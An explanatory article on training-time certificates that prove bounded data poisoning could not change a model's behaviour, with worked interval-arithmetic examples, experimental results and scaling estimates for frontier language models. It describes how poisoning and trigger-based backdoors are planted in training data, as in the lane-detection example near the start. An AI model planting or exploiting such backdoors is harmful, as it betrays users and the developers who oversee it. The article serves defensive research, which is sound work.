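# Whether verifying the training process could give guarantees for frontier AI models

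## What a training-time certificate proves

A training-time certificate is a mathematical proof that no tampering with a model's training data, within a stated limit, could have changed a stated behaviour of the finished model. The behaviour may be as small as one answer to one question. Such proofs are of interest because developers train AI systems on huge collections of text and images that nobody can check item by item. Much of this material comes from the public internet, where almost anyone can contribute to it. Researchers have so far produced certificates for small neural networks, for the last layers of somewhat larger ones, and for groups of small language models that vote on an answer. They have not produced one for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its time, which learns from trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Whether they could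 is still unknown and depends a good deal on the detailed assumptions of the proof.

### Training, and how bad data gets in

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent is the usual way to set them. The training program starts from some initial values, runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a score of how wrong the outputs are. It then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. To lower the loss, the program subtracts the gradient times a small number, called the learning rate, from the parameters, then moves on to the next batch. The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients of its examples, so each example affects the model only through its share of these averages.

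Poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data in order to change the trained model. An attacker may want to make the model useless, or to cause wrong outputs on a few chosen inputs while leaving its behaviour normal everywhere else. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-detection system that misreads the road markings when a traffic cone is in view. Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger.

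Most defences look for signs of known attacks. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as an arms race in which even the newest defence guarantees nothing against the next attack. A certificate instead proves that tampering up to a certain amount would have made no difference, so nobody has to detect it.

### Two attackers

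The literature has two standard definitions of "a certain amount". Both start with a poisoning budget, k, the largest number of training examples the attacker can tamper with.

The bounded attacker can alter up to k examples, moving each input by a distance of at most ε and each label by at most ν. Flipping a class label counts as a bounded change. The unbounded attacker can replace up to k examples with anything. This attacker is more realistic for web text, since a person who can publish a page can write whatever they like on it.

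Researchers usually assume that both attackers have complete knowledge of the training code, the starting parameters, the data and its order, but can change only the data. They assume this much knowledge because a proof that holds against an attacker who knows all of this also holds against one who knows less.

The number of training examples an attacker can change, k, is by itself a poor measure of how strong a certificate is. On a toy two-dimensional dataset, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues found that letting the attacker flip 5 labels produced bounds about as wide as letting it slightly change the inputs of 200 examples. For a model of household electricity use, they could still bound the error usefully even when the attacker could alter every record, because each alteration had to be small. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea,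 2026) therefore describes the attacker by four numbers: how many training examples change, how far their inputs move, how far their labels move, and how far the input at test time moves. It then examines which combinations a model can withstand.

### From datasets to parameters

The direct way to prove that tampering could not matter is to retrain on every dataset the attacker could have produced. This is feasible for one flipped label among 128 examples, and Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues did it to check their method. But it quickly becomes infeasible for larger problems. There are more than 10²¹ ways to choose 5 examples out of 60,000, and if the attacker can alter input values continuously, the number of possible datasets is infinite.

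The way round this is to stop tracking datasets and track parameters. Write D for the training set, T(D) for all the versions of it that the budget allows, and M(D′) for the parameters that training on a version D′ ends with. The reachable set is the collection of all these end points. Nobody can usually compute it, but it may be possible to compute a larger and simpler set Θ that encloses it. Let J be any measure of the harm an attacker wants to do. Then

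max of J(M(D′)) over all D′ in T(D) ≤ max of J(θ) over all θ in Θ.

The maximum harm over Θ is at least as large as the harm caused by training on the most harmful dataset. Training on that dataset produces certain parameter values, which lie in Θ because it encloses all the values training can reach.

The two sides need not be equal, since Θ may contain parameter values that no permitted dataset produces. If none of the values in Θ are harmful, then no permitted dataset can produce a harmful model. But if Θ does contain harmful values, a permitted dataset may or may not be able to produce them. The inequality holds for any J, so an auditor can compute Θ once, while the model trains, and later use it to check for as many kinds of harm as they like, including backdoors.

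### Abstract Gradient Training

The two papers by Sosnin's group at Imperial College London develop Abstract Gradient Training, a general procedure for computing Θ that runs alongside ordinary training. The form of Θ that takes the least computation is a box, with a separate lower and upper limit for each parameter.

1. Start from a single point. The initial parameters are known, so the lower and upper limits coincide.
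2. For each example in the batch, bound its gradient over the whole current box. This uses interval arithmetic, the ordinary rules of addition and multiplication extended to ranges: a weight between 1 and 2 times an input between 3 and 4 gives something between 3 and 8. The program pushes ranges forward through the layers to get a range for the output, then backward to get a range for every entry of the gradient.
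3. Add the worst k changes. For each parameter, work out how far tampering with each example could push that example's gradient up, take the k largest pushes, add them to the sum of the upper limits, and divide by the batch size. Do the same downwards.
4. Update the box. The new lower limit is the old lower limit minus the learning rate times the largest possible average gradient. The new upper limit is the old upper limit minus the learning rate times the smallest.
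5. Repeat for every batch until training ends.
6. Check a prediction. Interval arithmetic over the final box gives a range for the score of each possible answer. If the lowest possible score of the model's answer beats the highest possible score of every other answer, then every model in the box gives that same answer. To cover backdoors, let the input range over all permitted triggers as well.

By induction, the box encloses all reachable parameters after every training step. It encloses them at the start, and if it encloses them before a step, then pairing the extreme parameters with the extreme gradients gives a new box that encloses them after the step.

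In step 3, the program picks the worst k examples for each parameter independently, although a real attacker must choose one set of k examples for all parameters. This shortcut reduces computation and never underestimates what the attacker can do, but it makes the box bigger.

The unbounded attacker can insert an example with an arbitrarily large gradient, so no finite box is large enough. The program therefore clips every entry of every example's gradient to the range from −κ to κ. An inserted example can then shift the sum for each parameter by at most κ in either direction. For each parameter, the largest possible sum comes from removing the k examples with the smallest gradients and adding k contributions of κ. The smallest possible sum comes from removing the k examples with the largest gradients and adding k contributions of −κ. The certificate applies only if the real training run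 clips its gradients in the same way, so against this attacker the method certifies a slightly modified version of training.

Interval operations take at most about four times as much computation as ordinary ones, and Sosnin, Müller and colleagues say the whole process typically takes less than twice as long as normal training. Their own timings vary more widely, with a step taking 53 seconds instead of 42 for a self-driving model, but 0.96 seconds instead of 0.10 for a classifier of retinal scans.

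### Two steps by hand

Take a model with one parameter θ, which starts at 0. Its loss on a label y is ½(θ − y)², so its gradient is θ − y. The learning rate is 0.1. Every step uses the same ten labels, six 1s and four 0s, and the attacker may flip one of them.

In step 1, each label 1 has gradient −1 and each label 0 has gradient 0, so the gradients sum to −6. Flipping a 0 lowers the sum to −7, and flipping a 1 raises it to −5. The average gradient is therefore between −0.7 and −0.5. The update moves θ against the gradient, to between 0.05 and 0.07. In the clean run, which has no tampering, θ is 0.06. So far the box [0.05, 0.07] is as tight as possible, because an actual flip produces each endpoint.

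In step 2 the parameter itself is uncertain. Over the box, a label 1 has a gradient between −0.95 and −0.93, and a label 0 has one between 0.05 and 0.07. Six of the former and four of the latter add up to something between −5.50 and −5.30. One flip can move the sum by 1 in either direction, so the average lies between −0.65 and −0.43. The new limits are

- lower: 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.093
- upper: 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.135

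This example is small enough that we can calculate the exact range and compare it with the box. Each update sets θ to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the average label. If the attacker flipped a 1, the average label is 0.5 and θ goes from 0.05 to 0.095. If the attacker flipped a 0, the average is 0.7 and θ goes from 0.07 to 0.133. The clean run reaches 0.114. The exact range is therefore [0.095, 0.133], and the box [0.093, 0.135] is about a tenth wider.

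The excess arises because the procedure computes the lower limit by starting from θ = 0.05 and subtracting the gradient for θ = 0.07, though θ cannot have both values at once in a single run. Interval arithmetic does not track that both values belong to the same parameter, and the error carries into every later step.

The same example shows why clipping is necessary. If the attacker could replace a label with any number, a single label of one million would move θ to about 10,000 in the first step. With gradients clipped at κ = 1, the box after the first step is [0.04, 0.07], only a little wider than the box for a flipped label.

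### Sound, complete, stable, correct

Suppose that this model, after its two steps, answers "yes" if θ is above some threshold and "no" otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.09, the whole box lies above the threshold, so the answer "yes" is certified. With a threshold of 0.10, certification rightly fails, because flipping one label lowers θ to 0.095 and changes the answer. With a threshold of 0.094, the answer is safe because every value that training can reach is above the threshold, but certification still fails because the box extends down to 0.093.

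A method is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it always certifies what is true, given enough computing time. Abstract Gradient Training with boxes is sound but incomplete, so a failed check is not evidence that an attack exists. A bound can also be vacuous, meaning that it is true but too wide to exclude any behaviour of interest. Exact methods add no excess width to the bound. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) presents the first sound and complete method for this kind of training, and demonstrates it on linear models with at most 320 training examples.

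Certificates also differ in what they prove about the answer. Whatever the tampering, an output certified stable is provably the same as after the clean run, and an output certified correct provably matches the right answer. Correctness is the stronger property, and it can be certified only where the clean model was right. If the right answer in the example was "no", the certificate at threshold 0.09 proves only that no single flip could have corrected the model's mistake. Rose and Oprea define robustness as stability. Experiments on classifiers often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs certified correct, which is a lower bound on the accuracy of any model poisoned within the budget.

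The certificate is still useful when the auditor has only the tampered dataset. If the attacker replaced at most k examples, the clean dataset is at most k replacements away from the one on disk, so a box computed around the actual run also contains the clean run. A stable prediction is therefore the one the clean data would have given.

### What the proof takes for granted

A certificate of this kind holds for one training run. The auditor must know the training code and settings, and the attacker must have no influence over them. It also assumes that the starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed, with each tampered example in the same position as the example it replaced. Sosnin and colleagues state in their paper on exact certification that the guarantee applies to a specific random seed. A run with another seed needs its own certificate. The assumption about order can be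 relaxed, for instance by taking the worst case over the whole dataset at each step instead of over one batch, but the bounds get looser.

The assumption that an attacker changes at most k positions can fail for language models, because developers filter and deduplicate the data before training. If a planted document causes the filter to drop another document, or shifts every later document by one place, an attacker who plants no more than k documents can still change more than k positions.

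Abstract Gradient Training lets the attacker make k changes in every batch, which is a large allowance if the poison is spread evenly. But an attacker with a fixed number of examples might get all of them into the same batch, so the guarantee for the whole dataset covers only k examples. In some of the electricity experiments, k was 100 in batches of 10,000, which is 1% of each batch but about 0.005% of a dataset of two million records. For cases where the attacker cannot see or choose the order of the data, Sosnin and colleagues suggest a statistical argument that the poison will probably be spread out. This gives a better figure, but the guarantee is no longer certain.

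### The distance to a frontier run

The runs that researchers have certified in this way are tiny. The standard electricity network has one hidden layer of 50 units and about 650 parameters, and one pass through its data in batches of 10,000 takes roughly 200 steps. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the certified run used all 60,000 images in each batch and took three steps. The self-driving model is larger, but its certificate covers only the fine-tuning of its last layers.

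For comparison, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 8.59 billion parameters, which is modest by current standards. Its pre-training took 3.5 million steps and about 10.5 trillion tokens. The model has about 13 million times as many parameters as the electricity network and took about 17,000 times as many training steps. The gap is wider for larger models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and it pre-trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens.

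The extra computation for interval arithmetic would be expensive at this scale, though a factor of two or four is conceivable. The width of the box is a harder problem. In the ten-label example, the box was already too wide after two steps with a single parameter.

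## Why cheap bounds widen with training length and model size

Researchers use boxes because they usually multiply the computation needed for training by only a small factor. For the household electricity model, Sosnin and colleagues measured 0.25 seconds a step instead of 0.12, and for MNIST 1.6 instead of 1.1. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, bound parameters in much the same way and also find that computation increases by a constant factor in theory. In practice, their program took 7.6 seconds for a toy run that normally takes 0.5, which they attribute to less optimised software.

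These timings come from small networks, and some parts of the method scale worse than others. Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients, but the program needs separate gradient bounds for every example to find the k largest contributions to each parameter's update. For the forward pass, Sosnin and colleagues also use CROWN, which bounds a network's output by linear functions of its input and is often tighter in deep networks. Their complexity formulas imply that CROWN multiplies the work by roughly the number of layers times the number of neurons per layer, which is tolerable for 50 neurons but not for a large model. Plain interval bounds avoid this extra work, so the main obstacle for them is the width of the box.

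### The dependence problem

In the ten-label example, each update subtracts 0.1 times the gradient, and the gradient is θ minus the average label. If two runs on the same labels have slightly different values of θ, the run with the larger θ also has the larger gradient. The update therefore subtracts more from the larger θ, and the gap shrinks by 10%.

Interval arithmetic pairs the lowest θ with the gradient of the highest, as in the two steps worked by hand, so the gap appears to grow by 10% at every step instead. The one label that the attacker may flip adds another 0.02 in both cases, so if w is the width before a step, the width after it is

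- for the box: 1.1w + 0.02
- for the exact range: 0.9w + 0.02

| Steps | Width of the box | True width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 23.3 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2,756 | 0.20 |

The labels are all 0 or 1, so their average lies between 0 and 1, and θ stays in that range whatever the attacker does. By step 19 the box is wider than that range, so the bound is vacuous.

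Lorenz and colleagues analyse the same effect in general. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so a parameter's interval can never get narrower during training. They also show that the bounds can start to diverge once the interval contains the optimum, even for a convex loss, which has a single valley and is the easiest case for gradient descent. In the ten-label example, if the attacker flips a 1, the best value of θ is 0.5, and the upper limit of the interval passes 0.5 at step 9. The lower limit has by then climbed to 0.232, and it falls from the next step on, even though the model keeps improving. Every run the attacker can cause ends between 0.5 and 0.7, but this method can never certify that θ is above 0.24.

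Assuming a weaker attacker delays the widening less than one might expect. If the attacker can shift one label by only 0.001 instead of flipping it, the box takes 90 steps to become wider than 1, instead of 19. Keeping the flip but using 10,000 labels instead of ten has exactly the same effect. In both cases the starting error is a thousand times smaller, but because it compounds, the box takes only about 70 more steps to become that wide.

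### Rewriting the update

There is an easy cure for this particular case. Write ȳ for the average label. Then

θ − 0.1(θ − ȳ) = 0.9θ + 0.1ȳ.

The right-hand side contains θ only once. Interval arithmetic gives exact ranges for such a formula because it cannot give a variable two values at the same time. It therefore gives the true width at every step for this version of the update.

This fix can fail when a model has several parameters, even if the model is linear. For example, a model might have three inputs that tend to rise and fall together. After collecting terms, the update might replace the first parameter with 0.8 times itself minus 0.15 times each of the other two, and do the same for the others. Any real difference between two runs then shrinks by at least 5% a step. But the width of each parameter's interval is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.1, so the box formed by these intervals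 grows by 10% a step. This happens because a box can't represent the fact that the first parameter is high only when the second is low. At each step, the program replaces a slanted, shrinking shape with the upright box around it, and the next bounds must also cover the box's empty corners.

In a deep network, the update usually has no terms to collect, because the gradient for one weight depends on products of other weights and on which neurons are active, and all of these change during training. One could bound how each gradient responds to each parameter and use those bounds to rewrite the update approximately. But this requires a table with one entry for every pair of parameters, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ entries for the 8.59-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 model. The bounds on these entries would also have to hold over the whole box, and they would be loose.

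The same problem occurs inside a single forward pass. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 2. One neuron computes x + y, and another computes x − y, or 0 if that is negative. The output is the second minus the first. Interval arithmetic bounds the first neuron between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, so it bounds the output between −4 and 2. But the output can never exceed 0, because the second neuron is never larger than the first. The paper's method uses mixed-integer programming to track these relationships between values within each training step, and its bounds can shrink as well as grow.

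### Other sources of width

Some of the excess comes from how the method models the attacker. It picks the worst k examples separately for each parameter. This adds little excess if the same few examples are the worst for every parameter, but Sosnin and colleagues consider that unlikely. A language model, for example, has separate parameters for reading each token in its vocabulary, and these change only when that token appears in the training text. One planted document can therefore change these parameters only for the tokens it contains. Yet even with k = 1, the box allows for a document that changes them as much as possible for every token in the vocabulary at once.

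The budget also allows for too many altered records over time, because it applies in full to every batch. In the electricity runs with k = 100, one pass over the data takes about 205 batches, so the box allows for some 20,500 altered records to certify against 100. Over 100,000 steps, a certificate against a single planted example would have to allow for 100,000 of them.

Counting the budget properly would not by itself solve this. Suppose the attacker in the ten-label example can tamper with only one of the 100 steps. The worst case for the interval method is tampering in the first step, because that error has the most time to compound. The box is then about 250 wide, only 11 times narrower than 2,756. In reality, the effect of early tampering fades, and a single tampered step can spread the final values by no more than 0.02.

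Bounds also widen with depth. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. Suppose it has 100 inputs, each uncertain by ±0.01, and weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically off by about 0.01. Interval arithmetic has to cover the case where all the errors add up, which gives ±0.1. In this example, each layer makes the bounds ten times wider even if the weights are known exactly. Sosnin and colleagues note that interval and CROWN bounds both tend to weaken exponentially with depth. In a model that predicts a number, changes to the inputs widen the bounds more than changes of the same size to the labels, because inputs affect both the forward and backward passes, while labels affect only the backward pass.

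The loss function also loosens the bounds. Language models and most classifiers use cross-entropy, which first turns the scores of the possible answers into probabilities that sum to 1. To find the highest possible probability of each answer, interval arithmetic combines that answer's highest score with the lowest scores of all the others, although these probabilities cannot all occur together. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens with equal scores, each uncertain by ±5, the upper limit for every token is 0.18, and these limits add up to about 18,000 instead of 1. The bounds on the gradients are loose too, because they are computed from these probabilities. Allowing for flipped labels loosens them further, because the bounds let each class be right or wrong independently of the others, whereas a real flip affects only two classes.

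Sosnin and colleagues report that their guarantees are weaker for problems with many classes than for yes-or-no questions or numerical predictions. To get any guarantee for MNIST, which has ten classes, they compressed each image from 784 pixels to 32 numbers and trained a linear model on those. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of classes at every token.

### The household electricity experiments

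The most direct evidence on how these effects combine comes from the household electricity model. Sosnin and colleagues trained versions of it while tracking a lower and an upper bound on its error on test data. They first varied the attacker. Altering more records, or altering the inputs or labels by more, always loosened the bounds. They then fixed the attack at 100 records per batch, with each input off by at most 0.01 and the labels left alone, and varied the training instead:

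- More neurons per layer, or more layers, gave looser bounds.
- Larger batches gave tighter bounds, because the same 100 records make up a smaller share of each average. The batches ranged from 100 to 10,000 records, so in the smallest the attacker could alter everything.
- A higher learning rate made the model learn faster and the bounds deteriorate faster.

The learning rate affects the width as the ten-label example predicts. In that example, the width of the box and the model's progress both depend almost entirely on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Taking ten times as many steps, each a tenth of the size, makes the box slightly wider, so a developer gains nothing by using smaller steps. Taking fewer, larger steps makes it narrower. With a learning rate of 1, the ten-label model reaches its optimum in one step, and the box is exactly [0.5, 0.7].

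Lorenz and colleagues found some support for this on a toy problem with two interleaved half-circles of points. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 1 increased certified accuracy from 71% to 75%, probably because training needed fewer steps, but accuracy fell to 72% at a rate of 10. These differences are small, and a large network would become unstable at much lower rates. Batch size made almost no difference, because their attacker can alter every example slightly and a larger batch doesn't dilute the attack. Large batches therefore help only if the attacker controls a fixed number of examples rather than a fixed share.

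Some of the width in the electricity runs must reflect real changes that tampering can make to the model. To see how much, Sosnin and colleagues altered 2,000 records in each batch to push two chosen parameters in various directions. The poisoned runs stayed close to the clean run, while the bounds covered a larger area. This suggests that the bounds are loose but doesn't show by how much, because the attack picked its records at random and a better one might have moved the parameters further.

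The authors write that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than is typical. Their experiments reflect this. The MNIST run took three steps, and a model trained on 3,000 two-dimensional points in the later paper by Sosnin and colleagues took ten, with all the data in every batch. Developers of language models can also use large batches, but they need far more than ten steps.

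### Extrapolating to 100,000 steps

We can't assume that the 10% growth per step in the toy example applies to a large model, because the rate depends on the learning rate, the architecture and the data, and none of these experiments measures it for anything like a language model. We can still work out what rate a long run could tolerate.

| Growth of the box per step | Total after 205 steps | Total after 100,000 steps |
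|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7 times | 10⁴³² times |
| 0.1% | 1.2 times | 10⁴³ times |
| 0.01% | 1.02 times | 22,000 times |
| 0.001% | 1.002 times | 2.7 times |

A growth rate of 0.1% per step would be barely noticeable in one pass over the electricity data, but it would make the bounds worthless over 100,000 steps. Good results on short runs are therefore very weak evidence about long ones. LLM-jp-4 took 3.5 million steps, so its tolerable growth rate would be 35 times lower than that of a 100,000-step run.

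The real rate would change during training. It falls when developers lower the learning rate towards the end, and it tends to rise as the box gets wider, because the network multiplies uncertain quantities together. It is also unclear how the optimiser would affect the rate. Sosnin and colleagues say that their framework also covers Adam, the kind of optimiser most language-model developers use, but they work out the bounds for plain gradient descent. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, and in interval arithmetic this can make the bounds very wide when the divisor might be close to zero.

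### What clipping changes

Clipping stops the exponential growth, and the method already needs it to defend against an attacker who can insert arbitrary examples. If every entry of every gradient lies between −κ and κ, a parameter's interval can widen by at most 2κ times the learning rate in one step. In the ten-label example with κ = 1, this is 0.2 per step, so after 100 steps the interval is at most 20 wide instead of 2,756. That bound is still vacuous for a parameter that can only lie between 0 and 1.

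The cap is weak because it limits clean training just as much. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over the whole run. Clipping guarantees that a parameter ends within κS of its starting value, whatever the data. A clean run must also stay within this limit, so κS has to be at least as large as the distance the parameter needs to move. Taken alone, the cap therefore rules out only values that no training data could have produced. Lowering κ tightens the cap but also makes the model learn less.

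The cap limits how wide the box can get over a long run. Suppose a run keeps κ = 0.05, a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 10,000, all values from the electricity experiments, for 100,000 steps, with one inserted example allowed per batch. The inserted examples alone add 0.02 to the width of each parameter's interval, which might well be harmless. If the uncertainty also spreads to the gradients of all the clean examples, the width can reach 200, far larger than a typical weight. The dependence problem, which clipping does not remove, pushes the width towards the upper figure.

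## What tighter bounds gain and what they cost

A box discards every relationship between parameters, which accounts for much of its excess width. Enclosures that keep some of these relationships give tighter bounds but take more computation, and researchers have used the tightest ones only on very small models.

### A ladder of enclosures

One step up from the box is the zonotope, which describes each uncertain quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the ten-label example, the average label is 0.6 + 0.1e, where e is −1 if the attacker flips a 1 and +1 if the attacker flips a 0. The first update gives θ = 0.06 + 0.01e, and the second gives

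0.06 + 0.01e − 0.1 × (0.06 + 0.01e − 0.6 − 0.1e) = 0.114 + 0.019e.

As e runs from −1 to 1, this covers [0.095, 0.133], the exact range, which is narrower than the box. The result is exact because the parameter and its gradient share the same e, so they can't take contradictory values. Zonotopes can also slant, so they add no excess in the three-parameter example, where the box grew by 10% a step.

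These tighter methods handle multiplication poorly. If the training inputs are uncertain as well as the labels, computing each gradient multiplies uncertain inputs by uncertain parameters, and the next step multiplies the result again. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that the exact expression grows exponentially with the number of steps. The paper therefore replaces the products with new unknowns, which keeps the expression short but loses the information about where those terms came from. If this is done carelessly, the bounds diverge again.

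For ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large parameters, Zhu and colleagues found a replacement rule that always settles, and a formula for the enclosure it settles on. This enclosure contains the optimum for every dataset the uncertainty allows, so a verifier doesn't have to follow the training steps. On car and medical insurance data with uncertain labels, their method could certify every test prediction at levels of uncertainty where an interval method failed for most of them. The shortcut depends on ridge regression having a single optimum, which neural networks generally lack, and they expect other kinds of model to be difficult to handle.

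Linear programming applies more widely. The auditor writes the training run as a list of constraints: what the attacker may change, how each layer computes its output, how the gradients are computed, and how each update changes the parameters. A solver then finds the lowest and highest values a parameter can take under these constraints. But the constraints must be linear, and training is not linear because it multiplies uncertain quantities and involves yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker flips a given label or whether a neuron is active.

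The usual substitute for a product is the McCormick envelope, a set of four linear inequalities that limit the product based on the values of its factors. In the earlier example, the weight is between 1 and 2 and the input is between 3 and 4. When the weight is 1.5 and the input is 3.5, the envelope allows only products between 5 and 5.5, instead of anything from 3 to 8. For the yes-or-no choices, the linear program allows fractions, so the attacker can half-flip two labels instead of flipping one.

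The solver can also bound combinations of parameters, such as the sum of two of them. Each of these bounds requires another optimisation and adds a flat face to the enclosure, turning the box into a polytope that can exclude corners no run reaches.

Mixed-integer programs give the tightest bounds because they keep the yes-or-no choices as whole numbers. If they also keep the products exact and cover the whole training run, they describe exactly the runs the attacker can cause. They can also apply the poisoning budget once to the whole dataset, instead of allowing k new changes in every batch.

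### One flipped label among 128

Sosnin and colleagues compared these methods on a ten-parameter classifier that learned in 14 steps to separate two interleaved half-moons of points. The attacker could flip one of the 128 training labels. For each method, the researchers computed a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, then added up the ten gaps between the limits.

| Method, applied to the whole run | Products | Yes-or-no choices | Total width | Seconds |
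|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | intervals | intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Linear program | approximate | approximate | 207.7 | 157 |
| Quadratic program | exact | approximate | 201.9 | 33,157 |
| Mixed-integer linear program | approximate | exact | 16.6 | 9,020 |
| Mixed-integer quadratic program | exact | exact | 15.3 | 3,240 |

The exact program gives bounds about 22 times tighter than intervals and takes about 1,500 times as long. No box could be tighter, because retraining with each possible flip showed that at least one flip reaches each of its limits. A few predictions that no flip changes still remain uncertified, because the final box has corners that no run reaches.

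Nearly all the improvement comes from keeping the yes-or-no choices exact. Making only the products exact reduces the width from 207.7 to 201.9, while making only the choices exact reduces it to 16.6. Products may matter more in a deep network, where training multiplies the weights of different layers together. But if the choices matter as much there, relaxations that take little compute will recover little of the lost tightness.

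### Solving the run in pieces

A program for the whole run needs a copy of all the parameters for each step. Sosnin and colleagues therefore also tried a rolling horizon, in which they solved a few steps together, drew a box around the result, and started the next few steps from that box.

For the linear program, lengthening the windows from one step to seven reduced the width from 311.3 to 228.5 and increased the running time from 66 to 105 seconds. For the exact program, windows of one, three, five and seven steps gave widths of 198.5, 79.0, 52.2 and 65.1, all much looser than the 15.3 for the whole run. The windows of three or more steps also took between 15 and 19 hours, while the whole run took 54 minutes.

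A likely reason is that everything in the whole run follows from one choice among 128 labels. From the second window on, the parameters can start anywhere in a box, and the attacker can choose a new label in each window. The solver also stopped after an hour on each subproblem, which may be why seven steps gave a looser result than five.

*MIBP-Cert* uses windows of a single step, but on networks with a hidden layer. For a model with m parameters, it solves 2m optimisation problems exactly at each step, then draws a new box. Lorenz and colleagues compared it with interval methods on a half-moon network of 102 parameters, where the attacker could shift every training input slightly. For shifts of up to 0.001, all the methods certified about 82% of test points as correct. For shifts of up to 0.01, *MIBP-Cert* still certified 81%, against 72% for their earlier *FullCert* and 69% for Abstract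 Gradient Training. *MIBP-Cert* took 19 seconds for one pass through the 100 training points, even for the smallest shifts, while the interval methods took a few hundredths of a second.

Computation time rises quickly with model size. Widening the hidden layer from 10 to 30 neurons roughly tripled the number of parameters but raised the time for one pass from 1.2 to 27.7 seconds. *FullCert* is fast enough for image data, but its guarantees there are weak. In a test on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, where the attacker could alter each pixel by only 0.0001, Lorenz and colleagues certified 60% of test images after training from scratch, while guessing would get about half right.

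Exact steps can also represent the tampering more precisely. Using a health survey of 714 older adults, Lorenz and colleagues certified that 91.5% of the model's predictions would be unaffected even if respondents had overstated their mental health by one level. An ordinary box can't represent this one-sided error in categorical answers without also allowing nonsensical combinations.

Lorenz and colleagues argue that exact steps prevent divergence when the loss is convex, because every parameter value in the box then moves towards the optimum. The argument doesn't cover the new box drawn around the values after they move. In the three-parameter example, the loss is convex and the bound on each step is exact, but the box grows by 10% a step.

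Longer windows solve the problem in that case. The box grows by 2% per window if the program redraws it every five steps, but shrinks by about 2.5% per window if the program redraws it every six. A window is long enough once training has reduced the differences between runs by more than the redrawing adds, so no window length works if training amplifies those differences.

### Exact answers for whole runs

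In their 2026 paper on exact certification, Sosnin and colleagues put the tampering, the training and the final test into one program, which removes even the final box. Each poisoned dataset the solver finds is a real attack, so the harm it causes is a lower bound on what the attacker can do. Relaxations of the program give an upper bound. If the two bounds meet, the answer is exact, and if time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

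The models all have a single linear layer, and the three training sets have 80, 100 and 320 examples. Within one hour, the solver could prove optimality on half-moons only for attacks that flip fewer than six labels. The solver searches for strong attacks partly by retraining on many tampered datasets at once, which can cover every combination for up to about four flips. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose 4 labels out of 100, and 75 million ways to choose 5. The exact program can therefore handle only slightly more label flips than brute force.

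The program is more useful when the attacker can change values continuously, because nobody can list all the possible datasets. On diabetes progression data, it found the worst attack that alters 50 of the 320 labels by up to 0.5 each. This attack makes the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

Earlier incomplete methods, including Abstract Gradient Training and *MIBP-Cert*, certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting in the paper. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, which dilute the poison very little. The comparison therefore shows how much an exact method can gain on small problems, but probably overstates the gain on large ones.

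### The size of the program for a large network

Sosnin and colleagues published formulas for the size of these programs, up to constant factors. Take a network with L layers of W neurons each, trained for T steps on batches of B examples. Leaving out the terms for the dataset itself, which are small here, the exact program has

- yes-or-no variables: W × L × B × T
- continuous variables: W² × L × T + W × L × B × T

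The first formula counts whether each neuron is active for each example at each step. The second counts a copy of every weight at each step, plus the output of every neuron for every example.

The network has 40 layers of 10,000 neurons and about four billion weights. Training it for 100,000 steps on batches of 1,000 examples gives about 4 × 10¹³ yes-or-no variables and 4 × 10¹⁴ continuous ones. Storing one value for each continuous variable, at the precision solvers normally use, would take about 3.5 petabytes. By comparison, the half-moons classifier had ten parameters and was trained for 14 steps.

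This estimate is low for a language model. Each neuron processes every token separately, so B × T should be the total number of tokens. With the 10.5 trillion tokens used to pre-train LLM-jp-4, the same network would need about 4 × 10¹⁸ yes-or-no variables.

Relaxing the program to a linear one removes the hard choices but makes it larger. The linear program needs a separate variable for each product of a weight and an input in every example, for a total of W² × L × B × T variables, or 4 × 10¹⁷ in the first estimate. Linear programs are easy to solve in theory, but nobody can solve one of that size.

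Language models also use functions that these programs can't represent exactly. The exact encodings cover the squared error and the hinge loss, which consists of straight-line pieces. Cross-entropy contains exponentials and logarithms, and Sosnin and colleagues say that only relaxations of it are possible. Attention, the part that lets each token draw on earlier ones, multiplies token representations together and then uses exponentials to convert the results into weights. A quadratic program can encode the multiplication but can't represent the exponentials exactly. Neither group's published encodings include attention.

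Lorenz and colleagues handle curved functions by enclosing them between straight lines, so these functions are not a fundamental barrier. Using more line segments gives a tighter fit, but each one makes the program larger. The method would then be complete only up to a chosen precision, which is enough for most purposes.

### What NP-hardness implies

Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard in general, so a method that solved every such program quickly would also solve a huge family of other problems for which most researchers believe no fast method exists. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that even for a finished network of a common type, deciding whether a small change to one input can fool it is NP-complete. A training-time certificate has to cover many such computations, so probably no method is both exact and fast for every training run.

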